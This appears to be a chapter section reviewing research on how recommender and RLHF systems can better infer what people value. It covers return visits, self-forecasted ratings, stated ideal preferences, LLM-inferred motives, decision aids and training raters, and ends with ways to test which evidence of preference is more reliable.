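A designer who suspects that a system misinterprets people's behavior can keep its predictions and change what it treats as evidence of what they want. Researchers have tried using return visits, answers to direct questions and motives inferred by language models as evidence. Others have tried to change people's behavior to fit the system's assumptions. Most of these repairs add a new kind of evidence, unlike the attempts to learn biases and values from the same behavior. Several improved decisions in experiments, but every repair depends on new assumptions.

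### Coming back instead of scrolling on

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the impulsive system 1 can keep Ana watching videos, but the thoughtful system 2 decides whether she opens the app. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues therefore propose estimating utility from how often people return to a platform. While Ana is watching, the next video is already in front of her. By the next day, the pull of the last one has mostly worn off, so whether she comes back probably depends more on what she got out of the session.

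Some returns are impulsive too, so the model allows for both kinds. It is a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another. Ana's rate of visits is

rate = μ + sum over past sessions of [α₁β₁ exp(−β₁s) + α₂β₂ exp(−β₂s)]

Here μ is the rate at which she would visit regardless of past sessions, and s is the time since a given session. That session directly prompts an average of α₁ extra visits through impulse and α₂ through utility, depending on how well its content matches her impulsive and considered tastes. The parameters β₁ and β₂ set how quickly the two effects fade. The new link is the assumption that β₁ is larger than β₂, so the effect of impulse fades faster.

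In the paper's simulations, β₁ is usually 4 and β₂ is 1. If time is measured in days, only 2% of the extra visits due to impulse come more than a day after the session, compared with 37% of those due to utility. Content that brings Ana back within hours but not later is therefore probably moreish.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the platform can recover both sets of tastes. The proof uses the fact that a sum of two exponential curves with different rates splits into its parts in only one way. It also assumes that a session's content doesn't depend on when the user visited before, which is false for a feed that adapts to recent visits.

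They tested the method on simulated users who followed the model exactly. Recommending items by their estimated utility produced the highest possible utility. Recommending them by the combined pull of impulse and utility produced little more than half as much when the two tastes conflicted even slightly. When both effects faded at the same rate, the method could not tell the tastes apart. That test used about a million sessions from one simulated user, so a real platform would have to pool data from similar people. The simulations show that the method works if its link is right, but they don't test whether the link is right for real users.

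The mathematics separates a fast effect from a slow one, but calling the slow one utility is an interpretation. Habits can also last. Bob has returned to cigarettes for years, so if the link equates lasting returns with utility, it would imply that he values smoking. Agarwal and colleagues deliberately leave long-term addiction out of their model. They cite evidence that utility and long-term retention tend to go together, and they expect return visits to be a better guide to utility than engagement on average.

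Morewedge and colleagues suggest looking for habits by comparing new users with experienced ones. If experienced users kept returning to content that new users soon abandoned, habit could explain the difference. But the experienced users could also be the people who liked the content enough to stay.

### Asking people what they will like

A platform can also ask people what they want. This replaces the assumption that people do what they want with the assumption that they know what they want and report it honestly.

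Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, compared people's forecasts of their own ratings with a recommender system's predictions. From March 2023 to May 2024, the film site MovieLens asked members on its homepage how they expected to rate films they said they hadn't seen. Members made 26,020 guesses. For 551 of these, made by 277 members, the member rated the film at least a day later. The researchers compared these guesses with MovieLens's own predictions and with those of models they trained on up to 33 million ratings.

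| Forecast | Correlation with the later rating | Average error, in stars | Pairs of films in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member's own guess | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| All machine forecasts combined | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Ratings of similar films | 0.56 | 0.73 | 67% |
| Matrix factorization | 0.54 | 0.73 | 64% |
| MovieLens's recommender | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |

The last column covers pairs of films that the same member later rated differently. On this measure, the members clearly beat MovieLens, but their lead over the trained models could be due to chance. Adding a member's guess to all the information available to the machines reduced the squared error by 26%. Members' earlier guesses about other films were no substitute, so a platform would have to keep asking members for new guesses.

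Members made 238 guesses about films that they reported as unseen but had already rated, typically years earlier. The machines predicted those ratings at least as well as the members did. The films were mostly popular older ones, and the members had rated a great many others. Even in these cases, the members' guesses had a correlation of 0.67 with the old ratings, which the guesses could not have influenced because the ratings came first. This is good evidence that the guesses contain real information about taste, and that people don't simply rate films to match their earlier guesses.

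Members ignored 98.8% of the prompts, and MovieLens had to show about 115 for each guess it collected. Members went on to rate 10.2% of the films they guessed they would give five stars, but only 0.6% of those they guessed they would give one. The members' lead remained when Chen and colleagues gave more weight to the kinds of guess that rarely led to a rating. But that weighting can correct only for differences the data recorded, and everyone in the study was a film enthusiast who had chosen to answer.

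The study improved the prediction of another behavior, rating a film, but didn't test whether asking leads to better recommendations. Guesses were nearly unbiased, differing from later ratings by only 0.02 stars on average, but the same person supplied both numbers, so both could misstate how much that person enjoyed the film. Someone who likes to be seen as a lover of serious cinema might guess four stars for a slow classic, be bored by it and still give it four stars.

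### Recommending what people would ideally read

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested recommendations in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They first asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read various news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to. They then trained separate models to predict the two answers for ten of the articles from people's reactions to 42 others.

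They then recommended one of the ten articles to each of 6,488 new participants. Some received the article they were likely to want most, some the one they would ideally want most, and some a random one. Everyone had to read the recommended article, whether or not they chose to. The table covers the 2,504 people in the first two groups for whom the models ranked different articles first. The figures in all but the first and last rows are ratings out of 7.

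| Outcome | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

Better prediction can't explain much of this, because the two models were about equally accurate, with average errors of 25 and 24 points on a 100-point scale. The experiment therefore comes close to changing the link while holding accuracy fixed, which none of the studies of Twitter, Facebook or Netflix did.

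Recommendations based on actual preferences also beat random ones on every measure, including how much better off these readers felt, so even an imperfect link was more useful to them than no prediction. That counts against the idea that acting on people's temptations generally leaves them worse off than ignoring their preferences.

The difference between the two links would probably be smaller in an ordinary feed, because the researchers picked the ten articles partly for how far actual and ideal preferences diverged. The "actual" model also learned from people's answers about what they wanted, so it differed somewhat from a system that learns from clicks.

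The new link assumes people's stated ideals are a good guide to their utility. But people may give flattering answers. The ideal model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual model was more likely to recommend a celebrity paternity scandal. Someone who thinks a responsible adult should read about personal finance may, for that reason, say both that they would ideally read the tips and, afterward, that the tips left them better off. Khambatta and colleagues asked these questions just after a single article and didn't follow up on whether anyone's finances improved. Readers' enjoyment also fell, and enjoyment is presumably part of what makes an article good for them.

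### Guessing at motives

Someone who watched Ana work for a few days might form a theory about her motives. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to do this from screenshots, partly in response to the inversion problem. One model describes what the user did. Another groups the observations from each day, often placing the same observation in several groups, and proposes a motive that would explain each group. It then repeats the process across days. In one of the paper's examples, a user switches between three note-taking apps, spends an hour setting up keyboard shortcuts and abandons a half-written outline. The proposed explanation is that setting up productivity systems energizes this user more than using them.

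Nine participants rated statements about themselves from −3 to 3. They gave the inferred motives an average of 1.17 for revealing something important about who they were, compared with −0.37 for statements from an existing system that mostly recorded facts. The motives averaged 1.30 for accuracy and the existing system's statements 1.72, but with so few participants, that difference could be due to chance.

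Twelve other participants then rated actions proposed by two AI agents. For a student preparing a research presentation, an agent given only information about the task proposed writing an outline, while an agent also given the inferred motives proposed drafting questions that the examining committee might ask. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the second agent's proposals higher for addressing their underlying needs (4.60 to 3.84), and rated both agents' proposals 4.87 for immediate usefulness. These scores cover only the proposals; the agents attempted some of them and completed 72% of those, often not very well.

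This link relies on the language model's assumptions about why people behave as they do and what is good for them. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that some such assumptions are unavoidable, but the model's are hard to inspect and sometimes wrong. The system treated one participant's cooking with friends as a problem for his research. He agreed that the two competed for his time, but not that this was bad. The system also drew conclusions about another participant's character from her spring break.

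Participants' approval is also a weak test of a system meant to reveal motives they hadn't noticed. A statement such as "takes on too much and then avoids the hardest task" might seem accurate to nearly anyone with a deadline. Zhao and colleagues could check for this by mixing in statements inferred from other participants' screenshots.

### Helping people make the choice

Ludwig and colleagues propose using algorithms to improve people's decisions, rather than to infer good preferences from bad decisions. They want people to reach what the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, which they take to mean making the considered choice (D* in their formula). An algorithm could explain the options, forecast their consequences and warn of common biases. If this worked, the error ε would shrink, and people's choices would be better evidence of what they want.

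They model this on Save More Tomorrow, a retirement program in which workers discussed their plans with a financial consultant. Of those who did, 28% raised their savings immediately, 56% arranged to do so at their next pay raise, and 16% chose no increase. A default that enrolled everyone in the same plan would not have shown these differences.

Better explanations can also show that an old link was wrong. In New York City, 47% of people summoned to court for low-level offenses failed to appear, and the courts penalized them as if they had chosen not to. When researchers redesigned the summons form to put the time and place near the top, the rate fell by 7 percentage points. Some of those people had evidently been confused. Ludwig and colleagues show that a language model can write a similarly clear summons and explain credit card terms, but they didn't test whether people who read its explanations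 made better choices.

The new assumption is that the algorithm brings out a person's own judgment and doesn't replace it. But an assistant has to decide which facts to mention first and which impulses to call biases. The proposed test is whether a person makes the same choice when it is framed differently, which can't show whether the assumption holds. Bob would keep smoking however anyone described the decision, so his smoking would pass. A choice that a very persuasive assistant had talked him into might also pass.

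### Training raters to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) keep the system's link and try to make it true by changing how people express their preferences. Raters compared short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid. The vehicle lost 1 point for each move, gained 1 for a coin, and gained 50 for reaching the goal.

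Most RLHF systems assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward, called the partial return. People may instead prefer the clip with the better decisions, measured by regret, which is how far its moves fall short of the best possible ones. Suppose that in one clip a vehicle makes three moves away from the goal and picks up a coin, and in another it makes three moves straight toward the goal. The first clip has the higher total, −2 against −3. But it leaves the vehicle six moves farther from the goal than the second clip does, so it has a regret of 5 and the second has none. A system that assumes the wrong rule will misinterpret a person's choice between them.

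Because the researchers had taught participants the true rewards, they could check what a system learned from each group's choices. The table compares each group with raters who had no such help.

| Intervention | Assumed rule | Did choices fit the rule better? | Did the system learn better rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing each clip's score | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | Yes | Yes |
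| Training raters in the rule | Partial return | Yes | No, worse |
| | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training them on a different game | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | No clear change | Yes |
| Rewording the question | Partial return | Slightly | Yes |
| | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |

Rewording is the easiest of these to use. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices toward partial return. But in a version of the game with random tunnels, a question written to encourage a third rule significantly moved choices toward regret instead.

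The third row shows a reversal in data from real people, though an unusual one. The assumed rule predicted the raters' choices better because the raters had changed, and the system learned worse rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to rewards being difficult to identify from partial return. For example, raters who judge a clip only by what happens in it reveal nothing about the value of a goal that no clip reaches. Each group had only ten raters, and the researchers judged the last column by comparing graphs, so the result needs repeating.

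Changing the model may be easier than training the raters. In the second game, untrained raters' choices fitted the regret rule better than trained raters' choices fitted partial return. Knox and colleagues had earlier found that regret also predicted people's choices better than partial return and led to better rewards, so a more accurate human model helped there.

Training raters relies on the assumption that they learn a new way to express their values without changing the values themselves. The researchers set the values in the game, but a person trained to rate medical advice by its immediate outcomes might apply that rule perfectly and no longer report that they care about the long term.

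### How to tell a better link from a worse one

Return visits, survey answers and trained ratings are all still behavior, so a system needs some account of how values produce them. Suppose Ana rates her ideal interest in an article about pensions at 70 and in one about celebrities at 40. If she answers honestly, she would rather read about pensions. If she adds 40 points to anything that sounds worthy, her real figure for pensions is 30, and she would rather read about celebrities. Both accounts fit her answers exactly, so more data of the same kind would not show which is right, as with Bob's smoking.

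The most direct evidence comes from cases like the delivery game, where researchers already know the values and can see which link recovers them. But a link that works for points in a game may fail for films or cigarettes.

Changing people's circumstances can help distinguish between two links that predict different responses. Suppose a platform turned off notifications for a random group of users for a month. If people had been returning mainly out of a habit that notifications triggered, visits should fall sharply, and few of those who stopped should say they missed the app. If they had been returning because the app was useful, most should keep opening it without a reminder.

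To test whether a new link improves decisions, a platform could build two recommenders, one with the old link and one with the new, that predict their own targets equally well, and randomly assign users to them. It should judge the recommenders by a measure that neither used in training and that is unlikely to share their biases. For the news readers, it could check months later whether those who received the finance articles had paid off more debt, if that was one of their goals. The platform could also let people try both feeds for a few weeks, explain how each works, and ask which they want to keep.

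If people chose the ideal feed, kept using it and made progress on their own goals, flattery alone would be a poor explanation. But they might choose the ideal feed and then hardly open it, much as one of Anwar's coauthors ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* and sent it back unwatched. The platform would then have to decide whether the choice or the neglect was better evidence of what they wanted.
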